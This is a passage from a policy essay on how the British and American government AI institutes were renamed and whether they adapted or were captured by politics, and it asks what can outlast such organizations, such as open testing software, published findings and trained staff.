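The age of the field may explain less about the renamings than the original argument supposes. Of the other possible causes, each institute's association with one government fits the timing best. Britain's institute began as Rishi Sunak's project and America's as Joe Biden's, and both were renamed within eight months of a rival party taking office. Even a new government that valued the work had a reason to make it look like its own. This cannot explain the American center's third name, which came from the same president as the second.

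The lack of a statute made the changes easy, but a statute mostly protects an institute's legal existence, which none of the institutes has lost yet. The cases of CISA and the science board suggest that a government can technically comply with such a law and still remove an agency's staff or a board's members. A statute would have done more to protect the American center's tasks, and perhaps its reports if Congress had required it to publish them.

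A larger budget does not necessarily protect an agency. The British institute had about eight times as much money as the American center and still had to change its name, and CISA, which is far larger than both, lost staff on a scale that neither institute has. But a body with $10 million a year depends on a handful of people, so losing its director does more harm. It also has few contractors, grant holders or local politicians with a reason to defend it. One of the center's few powerful supporters has been OpenAI, which by August 2026 had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to ABC News. That support is awkward because the center tests OpenAI, even if the company's advice is good.

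Dependence on company goodwill best explains the 17-day loss of access, but it hardly explains the renamings. Of the institutes' weaknesses, it is also the one they share least with older agencies. The EPA can measure the air without a chemical firm's permission, and CISA's cuts came from its own government. An AI institute with ample money, loyal ministers and good staff can still have no new models to test if companies withhold them.

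The original argument is strongest here, though it applies only indirectly. A larger academic field might have produced more specialists outside the companies and more methods that work on public models, but it would not have owned the closed models.

### Adaptation or capture?

People who accept that the names changed for political reasons still disagree about the result. Kyle and Ian Hogarth presented the new British name as a clearer description of existing work, and MacKenzie, an advocate of AI safeguards, welcomed the American center's survival under its second name. They see adaptation, in which an institute changes its name but keeps its mission. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute feared that work for the defence establishment, without enough independence from industry, would make unsafe systems look safe. In Washington, Ro Khanna and other critics worry that officials are deciding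 what the center may find or say. These critics fear capture, in which an institute keeps working but serves someone else's purposes.

The adaptation reading fits a well-known theory. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations depend for support on looking the way powerful outsiders think they should, so they adopt approved titles, offices and procedures even where these do little for the work. If the approved form gets in the way of the work, they loosen the connection between them, which Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". The formal structure changes, but people work much as before. On this theory, replacing "safety" was an easy way to keep a government's support for tests that it might otherwise have stopped.

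The British institute fits well. It dropped "safety" from its name and gave up a subject it had barely worked on, and it later warned a prime minister about the risk of humans losing control of AI. The network fits too, since its members continued to compare test results and kept the Americans involved. The American center fitted for about a year, during which it signed agreements with three more companies and published evaluations of Chinese models.

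After that, the theory works less well. Decoupling depends on outsiders accepting appearances and not looking closely at the work. In 2026 the White House picked and removed a director, reportedly stopped the reports and had senior officials answer to its own staff, so it plainly cared about more than the name. Secrecy can also be part of decoupling, because close inspection would expose the gap between form and work. Secrecy may be harmless for a school or a hospital, but an institute whose value lies in telling outsiders what it found loses much of its purpose if it protects itself by keeping quiet.

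The White House and the AI companies are the two groups that might have captured the center. Evidence that the White House controls it is fairly strong. Evidence that the companies do is weaker, although they benefit if unflattering results about American models stay private. They have also seen the government's testing framework, which was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

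Nobody can show that a new name saved any of these bodies, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Australia put "safety" in the name of a new institute in November 2025, and American officials nearly kept it in theirs, so the word was evidently not fatal everywhere. Adaptation is the better description of what happened in Britain and in the network, and it was a fair description of the American center until the spring of 2026. Since then, capture by the White House has become the more plausible reading there, although a permanent director and a resumption of public reports would count against it.

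### What can outlast an organization

A mature field may protect the work more than the institution that does it. When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, people elsewhere knew how to do the same work. The office's reports stayed available, and Princeton University put them online. Several European parliaments had already set up similar offices, including Britain's in 1989 and Germany's in 1990. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, began its own technology assessments in 2002.

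The AI institutes have begun to acquire this kind of protection. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who would like Inspect, the British institute's testing software, to become the industry standard, note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, some of them American. Because the code is open, users could keep the software even if a minister closed the institute and stopped paying for improvements. Published findings are also hard to withdraw. The AI Security Institute has estimated that recent open-weight models match the hacking skills of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Other researchers can now check that estimate or build on it.

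People are harder to protect. A toxicologist who leaves the EPA can look for a job in a university department where colleagues know the work and students can learn it. AI evaluators have fewer such departments to go to, and many would probably join the companies whose models they used to test. Britain has the beginnings of an alternative in its AI assurance industry, which checks other organizations' systems and supports 12,500 jobs, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Only some of those jobs can involve frontier models, and though the jobs keep people in practice, they may not leave them free to publish or teach.

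The American center is more vulnerable on this count than its budget or name suggests. If it closed tomorrow, anyone could still read its July assessment of Kimi K3 and repeat the public part of the test. But whatever it has learned about American models since then would remain only in government files and the memories of its former staff.
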